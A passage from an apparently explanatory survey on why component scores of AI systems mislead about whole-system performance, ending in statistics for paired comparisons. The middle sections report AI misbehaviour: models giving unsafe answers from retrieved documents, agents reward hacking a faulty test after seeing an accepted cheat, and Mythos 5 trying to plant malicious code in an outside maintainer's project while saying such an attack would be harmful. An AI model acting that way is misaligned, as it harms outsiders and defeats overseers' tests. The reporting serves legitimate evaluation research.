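Gemini Flash's lead over GPT-4o at diagnosis was also small, at 1.5 points, and each score had a standard error of about 1.2. The lead did not carry over to the combined system. With the same gatherer and interpreter, Gemini Flash diagnosed 67.7% of patients correctly, while Claude diagnosed 70.6% and Llama 71.8%, although both had scored about three points below Gemini Flash when working alone.

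So the best explanation is that the gathering score rewarded ordering too few tests, and the diagnosis model handled the missing results badly. A team could check for the second problem by giving every candidate diagnosis model the same incomplete files and counting how often each one makes up a result. It could also let the diagnosis model ask for more tests, which the system in the study did not allow. The study covers four diseases at one hospital and uses models that are now old, so its exact numbers matter less than these two faults.

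### When better parts do give better systems

By contrast, Chen and colleagues, whose method for choosing a model for each module appeared earlier, expect better components to improve a compound AI system, just as a better processor or more memory usually improves a computer. They assume that a better model in one job never hurts another, and that the ranking of models for each job stays the same whichever models do the other jobs. If both hold, a team can find the best combination by improving one job at a time. With eight models and three jobs, this takes 24 tests per round, while trying every combination would take 512.

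The medical results are compatible with a fixed ranking of the gatherers. Claude did best, followed by Llama and then GPT-4o, both when GPT-4o did the other two jobs and when GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash did them. A better gatherer gave a better system both times, but GPT-4o had the highest component score despite being the worst gatherer of the three.

Scoring each module inside the running system, as Chen and colleagues do, reduces this risk, but looking only at the final result can also mislead a team. In their table arithmetic task, one module finds a problem in a table and another solves it. A simple search that changed one model at a time and kept whatever raised final accuracy did surprisingly badly. A better solver doesn't raise accuracy while the other module keeps finding the wrong problem, so the search can discard it. Chen and colleagues could still recognise the better solver by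 having another language model judge each module's output.

### More calls and more agents

Adding more copies of a good part can also make a system worse. Several of the same researchers showed in 2024 that asking a model a question more times and taking a vote on the answers can first raise accuracy and then lower it. This happens because questions differ in difficulty, and voting raises accuracy on those the model usually gets right but lowers it on those it usually gets wrong.

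Suppose half of a set of yes-or-no questions are easy, so that each call is right 80% of the time, and half are hard, so that each call is right 45% of the time. One call per question gives an accuracy of 62.5%. A majority vote over nine calls raises this to 68%, because accuracy on the easy questions improves quickly. With 101 calls, accuracy on the easy questions can't rise much further, accuracy on the hard ones has fallen to about 16%, and overall accuracy is only 58%. This can't be predicted from the single-call score, which averages the two kinds of question.

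Unlike models that vote independently, agents that work together have to communicate. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tested 32 language models on mazes, alone and in pairs. Models that did very well alone did worse when paired with an identical copy. The drop seemed especially severe in distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model. Results also depended heavily on which agent started the conversation, and weaker models did much better when a stronger one took the first steps.

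A pair of agents might do worse only because each sees part of the problem and the parts have to be combined. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) separated this difficulty from that of cooperating by giving a single agent both agents' partial information. Merging the information explained only a small part of the loss. Between 80% and 86% of the loss appeared when two agents had to work together, and changing the prompt recovered a substantial share. Developers should therefore try better instructions before looking for a stronger model.

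A model's score when working alone is also a poor predictor of how much it will contribute to a team. *Compositional RL* (2026) compared the two in five groups of models, using several methods of collaboration. In the three groups of larger or more capable models, it found no significant correlation under any method. The significant correlations came from groups of specialised or less advanced models, and the two highest reported for methods that train models to work together were only 0.29 and 0.10. These results do not show that stronger models make worse teammates.

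Teams of models can still solve some problems that no member can solve alone. *MoCo* (2026) found examples in areas including coding and general question answering. Anyone judging by the models' individual scores on these problems would have expected the team to fail.

### Safe models and safe documents

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested whether a RAG system is safe if its language model refuses harmful requests and its documents contain nothing dangerous. They asked 11 language models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest for each question. Another model, Llama Guard 2, classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

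Eight of the 11 models became much less safe with retrieval. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of questions without retrieved documents and 9.2% with them. Harmful documents explain only a small part of the rise. For 5.3% of questions, two judging models agreed that at least one of the five documents was unsafe. When all five were safe, Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time.

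The table shows the share of unsafe answers for four of the models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers based on safe documents. In some, the model put harmless information to harmful use. One document explained why people deny climate change and how to respond, and the model used it to write a misleading speech in favour of denial. In others, the model added harmful information of its own, although its instructions were to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training teaches a model to refuse direct questions but does not prepare it for requests to summarise sources.

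The experiment added documents and also changed the instructions, so the documents may not account for the whole effect. They do seem to matter, since even one document could change a model's behaviour and adding more tended to increase unsafe answers. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, and Claude's results suggest that the problem is not inevitable.

The models that were safest without retrieval were mostly among the safest with it, so a company could use safety tests without documents to choose between models. But it could not use them to estimate how many unsafe answers its users would receive. For Llama-3-8B, the estimate would be about 30 times too low.

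A system can also give few unsafe answers because it works poorly. Gemma-7B looked safe with retrieval, but it refused 22% of a set of harmless questions that the documents could answer, and answered only 43% correctly. A team should therefore test harmless requests alongside harmful ones. It should also write new attacks for the full system. An and colleagues found that prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards without retrieval often failed once retrieval was added, so reusing them could make the system look safer than it is.

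### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

A model that follows the rules when working alone may break them when it can see what other agents have done. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, a set of 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. Agents had instructions not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

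When agents worked alone, 7% cheated by writing code to pass the faulty test. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code, including whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Seeing the cheat explains only part of the change from 7% to 94%. The team instructions also said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and that sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. A cleaner comparison varies only the number of accepted cheats in the record. Going from none to one raised cheating from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1.

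Adding a very accurate reviewer did not stop cheating from spreading. Vaid had another agent review each submission, and it caught 99% of the cheats, approving only one of 172. The next agents could still read the rejected code in the record, and 59 of 172 cheated after seeing it. The reviewer's score measured only its verdicts, not what other agents did after reading the code. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

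Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 82% of agents cheated when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the record did not label it as accepted or rejected. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

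Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test every time. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% versus 32%), but most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem that an honest agent could not pass. Cheating has also spread without anyone planting it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a flaw in the automatic grader that let false proofs pass, and the system added those proofs to a shared library, where other agents found them.

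It is harder to tell how much agents influenced each other in real incidents. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the example of a group of agents that shared exploits on a message board. The agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid avoids this problem in experiments by choosing which agents see a cheat.

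A company whose agents share a record can run a small version of the same test. It can give an agent an impossible task, once with an empty record and once with a record that shows another agent cheating and having its work accepted, and compare what the agent does.

### Asking a model and watching it act

Developers often test a model's judgement by describing a situation and asking whether an action would be acceptable. An incident in July 2026 showed that a model's answer may not match what it does during a task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise in a simulated network. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. No real-world harm resulted.

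Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 had internet access during the test and that the cyber safeguards used for generally released models were off. The model took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs. Because the test conditions were unusual, that rate does not estimate how often a released product would do the same.

To find out why the attack happened, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with simulated tools in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. On long tasks, a model often works from a summary of its earlier progress. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it about the maintainer and the limits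 of the exercise.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every run. A test with only questions would have given the model a good score in a situation where it consistently acted badly. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

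Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

The questions did not put the model in the middle of trying to finish a difficult task. The researchers suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long tasks than to direct questions, but they didn't have the training details needed to check. They also found that Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as part of the exercise. For example, it took a file written for AI coding assistants as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although people who use these assistants also have such files. In the answers they examined,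 the clearly invalid reasons always favoured continuing the attack.

The company with the leave-booking agent could make the same comparison on copies of its systems. It could ask the agent whether the agent is allowed to cancel a colleague's leave to free up a day. It could then give the agent a request that is easiest to fulfil by cancelling a colleague's leave, and record what the agent does.

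Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in 8% or fewer, and two never did. The newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to recognise that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would remain if the newer models believed the task was real.

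## Why parts are tested separately, and when that is enough

A test of the whole system would have revealed the reversals described so far. Teams still test parts separately because full runs are expensive and slow and rarely show which part to repair, and because different teams or companies often own the parts. These are good reasons to keep component tests, but a team that wants to install a part based only on its component score also needs evidence that the score predicts how the whole system will perform.

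### What full runs cost

A team can measure a retriever's recall without running the language model, but testing an agent requires having it do the whole job many times. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, a little under two dollars each. Running a single benchmark one task at a time could take weeks, so they built software that spreads the work over hundreds of virtual machines.

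The leaderboard has grown since then. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) counts 29,923 runs but notes that many combinations of model, benchmark and scaffold are still missing because agent tests are expensive. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, calculated the cost of running one agent through each benchmark once. The table shows the costs for four of the benchmarks.

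| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding, reduced set) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| Online Mind2Web (web browsing) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 |

Even at these prices, the scores are imprecise. With 50 coding tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points. Reducing that to one point would take 2,500 tasks, or about $8,000 at the median price per task. A team comparing two versions of a part needs a score for each, though running both on the same tasks usually reduces the number of tasks needed. Repeated runs add to the cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running everything on the leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000.

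Using fewer tasks saves less computation when testing agents than in simpler tests. When models answer fixed questions, researchers have cut the computation by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For agents, Hugging Face puts the saving at a factor of 2 to 3.5. That estimate comes from Ndzomga's method, which keeps only tasks that were solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts, because tasks that almost every agent passes or fails do little to show which agents are better.

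With the best selection method in each setting, about 90% or more of the pairs of agents kept their order. The pairs that changed places probably had similar scores, as the old and new versions of a single system usually do. A reduced benchmark may therefore be good enough for a leaderboard but still miss the effect of replacing one part.

Cost is a much weaker reason to test parts separately for the company with the policy assistant, which can test the whole system on a few hundred short questions. Cost matters most for agents that work for hours and for parts that affect training, such as reward models.

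### Finding the part to repair

Teams that do test the whole system often don't know how to act on the result. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who work on products built from language models, and 17 of them had trouble turning test results into improvements. One described getting a score of 4.6 out of ten without knowing the cause. Another found that the fault could lie in "the combination of these six things", so the team had to develop a separate set of tests to find it. A third asked colleagues what they would do if only half of the product's answers were grounded in its documents, and the best reply was that they would monitor for trends.

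The researchers recruited a small sample through professional networks, social media and conferences, so 17 out of 19 is not an estimate for the industry. But the interviews do explain why a team with a good system test would still want component tests.

In *Position* (2026), a paper about benchmarks for coding agents, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues make a more general case for testing parts separately. A coding task can take an agent hours and produce only a pass or a fail. A fail shows that something went wrong but not what to fix, so the team has to change or remove parts one at a time and repeat the long runs.

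The final score is also easy to credit to the wrong part. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done by typing commands, Claude Opus 4.6 scored from 58.0% to 79.8% depending on the scaffold. Gorinova and colleagues compare this to ordinary software, where unit tests check individual functions and integration tests check that the functions work together. Integration tests are closer to real use, but they don't show which function broke.

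The six authors answer two objections to component tests. To people who think only end-to-end scores reflect real use, they reply that software engineers settled on using both kinds of test. To people who think component tests cost too much, they reply that crediting the wrong part for an improvement costs more, and that adding even one component measure helps. All six work at Tessl, which has published its own methods for evaluating parts of coding agents. They argue from experience and other people's results, and offer no experiment showing that component tests make repairs faster.

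The reversals expose a weakness in the comparison with software. A unit test checks a function against a specification, and the rest of the program relies only on what the specification guarantees. Wu and colleagues point out that learned models rarely behave like software modules because they have no explicit specification. A recall of 88% doesn't measure how distracting the other passages are, although that also affects the language model that reads them. So a team can't replace a retriever with one that has higher recall and expect the system to keep working, the way a programmer can when replacing a function with a faster one that passes the same tests.

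Finding the faulty part may not be enough to fix the system either. In the simulated shop, correcting the router made the agent worse. Zhang and Chang describe another simulation, in which a safeguard stops errors from spreading between steps and then restores an earlier state. Without the restoring step, the share of tasks completed fell from 83.3% to 2.6%, but a team that monitored only containment would have seen little sign of a problem because the safeguard still contained 99.5% of errors.

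None of this refutes Gorinova and colleagues, who want component scores alongside system scores. A team can use component scores to decide where to look for problems, but it then needs the system score to find out whether the repair worked.

### Who is responsible for the whole

In many organisations, the people who build a model never test the product it goes into. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021), Nahar, Zhou and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations. Several members of model teams said their responsibility ended when they delivered a model evaluated for accuracy. In several organisations the product team also had no plan for testing the finished system, or tested it only informally. Some companies left testing to an existing quality department that had never tested a machine-learning product. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any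 data from the product in use.

*An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) found signs of the same problem. One practitioner said it was unclear whether scientists or software engineers were responsible for system tests, and practitioners agreed that they needed better ways to tell whether a fault came from the model. Both studies were done before most companies used language-model agents. The people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed mostly bought access to models and did test whole products, so neglect of system tests may be worse in organisations that train their own models.

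Some of the separation is unavoidable. Wu and colleagues mention cloud companies' models that customers can't change, and models that feed hundreds or thousands of others. A company may retrain a personalisation model every few hours, but it can't retrain a large language model that often. A supplier with thousands of customers can't run all of their systems, so it publishes a component score, and only the customer can test the whole system.

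Component scores are also easy to publish and explain. Two laboratories can compare their retrievers by recall without agreeing on a language model, a prompt or a task. Inside companies, the choice of score also depends on who will read it. One person interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues chose F1 because the team wanted "one number that can be understood" by people who didn't know what F1 was. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which 77% of respondents evaluated language software mainly to report results in papers, though most of those respondents were academics.

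The EU's AI Act also separates models from systems. Recital 97 describes AI models as essential components of AI systems, but not systems on their own. Article 55 requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones, to evaluate the model. Article 9 requires companies that provide high-risk systems to test the system, using measures and thresholds suited to its intended purpose. A good model evaluation therefore doesn't replace the system test, but Article 9 requires that test only for high-risk systems.

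### What agent researchers report

Researchers who study agents test complete tasks more often than these reasons might suggest. Zhang and Chang reviewed 348 studies of parts that make decisions for an agent, such as tool selectors and failure monitors. They recorded whether each study reported a component score (which they call a local metric) and a result for the whole task.

| | Task outcome measured | Only a proxy for it | No task outcome |
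|---|---|---|---|
| Component score reported | 142 | 49 | 31 |
| No component score | 113 | 12 | 0 |

Of the 222 studies that report a component score, 31 have no task outcome of any kind. About half of those 31 are about selecting tools or other options from a list. But the field does not test only parts, since 255 of the 348 studies (73%) measured a task outcome.

The comparisons are weaker than these counts suggest. A paper can report both scores even if they come from different experiments. Zhang and Chang therefore examined 94 records of comparisons and related diagnostics from 42 studies. In 33 of these records, the researchers ran the changed agent and measured how well it performed its task. Of the 14 that give an interval or a significance test for the difference, nine favour the new part, one favours the old part, three are inconclusive, and one shows only that the new part was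 not worse by more than a set margin. Most of the other 19 also favour the new part, but nobody can tell from the published figures how many of those gains are noise.

Component and system scores diverged in two of the nine comparisons that documented keeping the agent's response to the part's decisions the same, both discussed earlier (the COLT tool retriever and Cho's database fields). Zhang and Chang warn against using these records to estimate how common divergence is in the 348 studies or anywhere else, because they chose the records for particular purposes and added some to check claims in drafts of their own paper. Language models also did much of the coding, and Zhang and Chang found and corrected some mistakes.

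### When a good marker leads to harm

A medical trial that waits for patients to die or recover can take many years, so researchers have long used substitutes for these outcomes. They often measure a marker, called a surrogate, such as blood pressure or tumour size. In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the marker and patients with a better marker do better, yet the treatment harms patients overall.

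Suppose a trial gives a drug to 1,000 patients and a placebo to another 1,000. The marker is either normal or abnormal after treatment.

| | Normal marker | Deaths among them | Abnormal marker | Deaths among them | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 400 | 20 (5%) | 600 | 90 (15%) | 110 |
| Drug | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) | 120 |

The drug doubles the number of patients with a normal marker, and patients with a normal marker are less likely to die whether or not they take the drug. But the drug causes ten more deaths than it prevents, because a side effect raises every patient's risk of death by five percentage points. Moving 400 patients from a 15% risk to a 5% risk prevents 40 deaths, and the side effect causes 50.

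A retriever can make the policy assistant worse if it finds the right passage more often but also returns similar, wrong passages that make every question harder to answer.

The best-known medical case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Heart attack survivors are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produce extra beats, and some drugs suppress those beats. Doctors first tried three such drugs on 2,309 patients (*Preliminary report*, 1989). In 1,727 patients (75%), at least one of the drugs suppressed the extra beats. Only these patients entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to receive the drug or a placebo, so the marker, extra beats, had already responded to treatment in every patient being compared.

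After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a matching placebo (3.0%). The 95% interval for the ratio of the two death rates runs from 1.6 to 4.5, so chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. The drugs had increased deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, which they were supposed to prevent. Journal Watch's summary of the final analysis lists 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses these drugs as its notable example of a misleading surrogate.

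### Predicting patients and predicting treatments

A marker can be good at predicting which patients will do well and still be useless for choosing a treatment. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) separates these two uses with examples from breast cancer. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no cancer left in the tissue that surgeons removed after drug treatment had less than half the rate of later events, such as relapse or death, of other patients. But treatments that produced this result more often were hardly any better at preventing those events. Treatments' effects on this marker explained 3% of the variation in their effects on later events.

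Survival without relapse was a much better marker. For a different group of breast cancer treatments, the effect on survival without relapse explained 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival. Using this marker could halve the time a trial takes.

The same distinction applies to AI systems. The question-by-question correlations from Brabant and from Schwartz and colleagues are like the link across patients, and easy questions may explain part of them. Before a company relies on recall, it needs a correlation across retriever swaps, showing that swaps with larger gains in recall brought larger gains in correct answers. Samuel and colleagues' comparison of 15 retrieval setups is closer to this kind of evidence.

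Buyse and colleagues also describe how a marker can stop working when people act on it. Doctors may give stronger treatment after surgery to patients who still have cancer. This can cancel the advantage of a first treatment that clears the cancer more often. An agent that searches again when its first results look poor does something similar, and retrieval scores had the weakest link to report quality with such an agent.

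### When a component score can stand in

These medical results suggest that a team should rely on a component score only if it predicted the effect of earlier changes of the same kind in the same surrounding system. The team should repeat this check whenever the kind of change or the surrounding system is different.

A new kind of change can break the link between a part's score and the system's performance, because it may have side effects that earlier changes lacked. Buyse and colleagues give this warning about drugs that work in a new way. For a retriever, a record from adjusting how the software divides documents is weak evidence about switching to a different type of search model. Using a part for a new purpose can also break the link. RewardBench 2 scores, for example, predicted results well in best-of-N sampling but poorly in training.

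Changes elsewhere in the system matter just as much. In ten trials in advanced bowel cancer, a treatment's effect on the time before the disease got worse explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it explained only 46%. Buyse and colleagues think this is probably because doctors had gained more effective treatments to use after the one being tested. An AI system can also change without its owner doing anything. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replace the model behind an online service without notice. A team should repeat the check from time to time even if it has changed nothing itself.

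Suppose the company with the policy assistant has kept records of ten retriever swaps. On average, each extra point of recall raised the share of correct answers by half a point, and predictions from this rule were typically off by 1.5 points. A new retriever with eight more points of recall should add about four points, give or take three. If it is the same type of retriever as before, the company could reasonably install it and test the whole system later. If recall rises by only two points, the expected gain is one point, give or take three, which is too uncertain to act on without a full test.

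Few teams have ten comparable swaps, and even ten or twenty medical trials can leave a wide margin of error. A team with a shorter record can at least ask three questions that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed for surrogates, as described in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*. Adapted to a new component, they are:

1. Could the part harm the system in a way that its score leaves out, as harder distractors do?
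2. Could something else, such as easy questions, explain why the two scores usually go together?
3. Could the part improve on different cases from those where improvement helps? The disparity model that got better at short distances, while most cars were far away, is an example.

If the answer to all three questions is "probably not", the component score deserves more trust. But the answers are judgements, and a team could easily have answered "probably not" about the heart drugs before the trial.

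Some decisions need less evidence. If a new part gives the same outputs as the old one for every input, the answers can't get worse, though the system's speed still can. A very low component score is usually enough to drop a candidate, because the worst that can happen is missing a part that would have worked well. One person interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues thought an evaluation should be "proportional to what is at stake". For example, a company can take more risk with a retriever it can switch back the next day than with a tool that books employees' leave.

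A team may also want to improve a component for its own sake and only need to know that the change does no serious harm. Zhang and Chang give the example of a new rule for when an agent may stop working. In 40 of 66 cases under the old rule, the agent stopped too early, without evidence that it had finished. Under the new rule, it never did. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a drop of up to ten percentage points in the share of tasks completed. The agent completed 97 of 132 tasks with the new rule and 92 with the old one, and the interval for the difference ran from zero to nine points in the new rule's favour. This result ruled out an unacceptable loss but didn't firmly establish a gain.

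### Training local scores to match the system's goal

A team can also change the component score to track the system score more closely. A simple way is to count the retrieved facts that the finished report needs, as nugget-based retrieval scores do. Decision-focused learning goes further by training a predictive model on how good the decisions people make with it are, so errors that don't affect a decision aren't penalized.

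Suppose the delivery company from earlier has to choose between two routes that take 30 and 32 minutes. Model A predicts 32 and 31 minutes, so its average error is only 1.5 minutes, but the driver who follows it takes the slower route. Model B predicts 20 and 40 minutes, so its average error is nine minutes, but the driver takes the faster route. Ordinary training would favour A, and decision-focused training would favour B. But a score designed for choosing routes can be wrong for other uses. If the company also used B's predictions to tell customers when a parcel will arrive, it would promise delivery ten minutes too early.

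*Optimas* (2025) applies a related idea to systems built from several AI components. It trains a separate score for each component, so that outputs with higher scores tend to lead to better final results. For the policy assistant, the company could retrieve two sets of passages for the same question, run the rest of the assistant on each, and see which leads to the correct answer. After enough examples, a small model could predict which passages will work better. The company could then use these predictions as the retriever's score and improve the retriever without running the whole assistant every time.

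This still requires full runs, because the examples come from them. The score also has to match the rest of the system. If the company replaces the language model, passages that used to confuse the assistant may become harmless, but the old score will still penalise them. *Optimas* therefore updates the local scores as the components change. The local score is itself a kind of reward model, and training a retriever hard against it could lead to reward hacking, so the company should still run the whole assistant on fresh questions before installing the retrained retriever.

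## Comparing two versions of a whole system

The tests suggested earlier for a new retriever, tool selector or critic all involve running the old and new systems on the same tasks. This is a paired comparison, and it has six steps:

1. Choose the outcome that matters, such as the share of leave requests completed correctly. List the harms that would block a release even if that outcome improved, such as booking leave for the wrong person.
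2. Keep everything except the part the same, including the language model, prompts, time limits and grading.
3. Run both versions on the same tasks, which should resemble real requests and be new to both versions.
4. Run each version several times on every task.
5. Count gains (tasks that only the new version solves) and losses (tasks that only the old version solves).
6. Decide by a rule written down before anyone saw the results.

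### Gains, losses and chance

Suppose the company with the leave-booking agent tests a new tool selector on 100 requests.

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 62 | 12 |
| Old version fails | 5 | 21 |

The old version completes 74 requests and the new one 67, a net change of −7 points. The outcome changed for only 17 requests. If the versions were equally good, each of those 17 would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5, in either direction, is

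2 × [C(17, 0) + C(17, 1) + … + C(17, 5)] / 2¹⁷ = 2 × 9,402 / 131,072 = 0.14

This calculation is an exact two-sided sign test, also called the exact McNemar test. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in seven. Four times as many requests, with the same rates of gain and loss, would give much stronger evidence of a difference.

| Requests | Losses | Gains | Net change | p | 95% interval for the change |
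|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 5 | −7 points | 0.14 | −15 to +1 |
| 400 | 48 | 20 | −7 points | 0.001 | −11 to −3 |

The smaller test doesn't show that the new selector is safe, since its result is compatible with a loss of 15 points. Even if the true loss is seven points, a test of 100 requests will reach p < 0.05 less than half the time. The number of tasks that gives an 80% chance of detecting a loss is roughly

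7.85 × (*c* − *δ*²) / *δ*²

where *c* is the share of tasks whose outcome changes and *δ* is the size of the loss. If *c* is 17%, the company needs about 265 requests to detect a loss of seven points and about 3,300 to detect a loss of two. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied a formula of this kind to 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard. The paired design typically needed fewer than half as many questions as an unpaired one, but 11 of the 40 comparisons still had too few.

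Teams should report gains and losses separately, as with a critic's recoveries and disruptions. *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) compared agents given sets of written instructions for office work with the same agents without them. The 18 comparisons produced 553 gains and 324 losses. Five comparisons had p-values below 0.05, but only three remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. A team that tries many versions of a part needs the same correction, or it will eventually pick one that scored well by chance.

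### How many runs

Some outcomes change between runs of the same system. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents*, Wu and Lim (2026) ran the same agent twice on 100 tasks, with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. The second run failed six tasks that the first had passed and passed nine that the first had failed. Those 15 changed outcomes are almost as many as in the invented test of the tool selector.

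A new agent that gives simple decisions to a small, fast model at first solved eight tasks that the old agent failed, and failed one that the old agent solved (p = 0.039). When both agents were run again, the new agent's lead shrank from seven points to four, with a 95% interval of −1 to 9 points, which includes zero.

Small differences early in a run can decide the outcome. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of one model on the same coding task at temperature zero. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then the model wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other, which led to different searches, and only one run fixed the bug. Across 12 setups, each run ten times on 500 tasks, the gap between a setup's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The researchers calculate that, with typical variation, a team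 needs about nine runs per version to detect a two-point difference and 36 to detect a one-point difference.

Those figures cover only variation between runs on the same 500 tasks. The choice of tasks adds uncertainty that more runs can't reduce. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these two sources of uncertainty using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions. For models that score about 50%, an unpaired comparison needs a difference of 11 points to be significant. Pairing their results by question reduces this to about 8 points, and also averaging many runs per question reduces it to between 2 and 4.

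Repeated runs of one task don't count as separate tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one setup led by 0.054 on average across five tasks, and by 0.300 on one of them. That task alone adds 0.060 to the average, so the other four together slightly favoured the other setup. The author ran everything three more times and averaged the repeats, which left five pairs of scores to compare, not 15. When the scores are averages rather than passes and failures, a team can use a paired t-test or repeatedly resample the tasks to get an interval.

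### Claims of "no regression"

Suppose that, on 100 requests, a new version fixes eight failures and introduces eight new ones. The net change is zero, but the 95% interval runs from −8 to +8 percentage points, so the new version could still be much worse. To claim "no regression", the company needs a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest drop it would accept. The new version passes only if the interval rules out any larger drop.

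With 32 gains and 32 losses on 400 requests, the interval is −4 to +4 points, so the version passes with a five-point margin but fails with a three-point one. If the two versions are equally good, the company needs about 500 requests for an 80% chance of passing with the five-point margin, and about 1,400 with the three-point margin.

A margin is easy to apply wrongly. Wu and Lim set a margin of two points in advance, but their rule compared it with the measured change instead of the interval. With the model Kimi K3, success fell by exactly two points, so the new agent passed. It failed the stricter test based on the interval, which Wu and Lim also report, because the interval ran from −5 to 0.

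With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the measured change was zero and the interval had zero width, which technically passes. But resampling always produces a zero-width interval when no task's result changed. A version that breaks 3% of all tasks has about a 5% chance of breaking none in a sample of 100, so even this result doesn't firmly rule out a loss of two points.

The margin should depend on how much harm a loss would do. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses two points because that was the smallest difference its 2,000 test items could detect, and advises a smaller margin where wrong actions are costly. *Operon-S1* (2026) calculates its margin from the variation between runs of the old system and tests borderline versions a second time. The drawback of this margin is that it allows larger losses on noisier benchmarks.

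If a test is too small for the margin it measures, it doesn't settle which version is better. *Stateful CARS* (2026) reaches this conclusion about a ten-point margin on 15 tasks, where two variants of one setup had moved the score by 13.3 points in opposite directions.

A decision rule can also limit harm or the number of newly broken cases:

- *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), a study of agents' long-term memory, required harm to fall by at least ten points, with p < 0.05, and accuracy to fall by no more than three.
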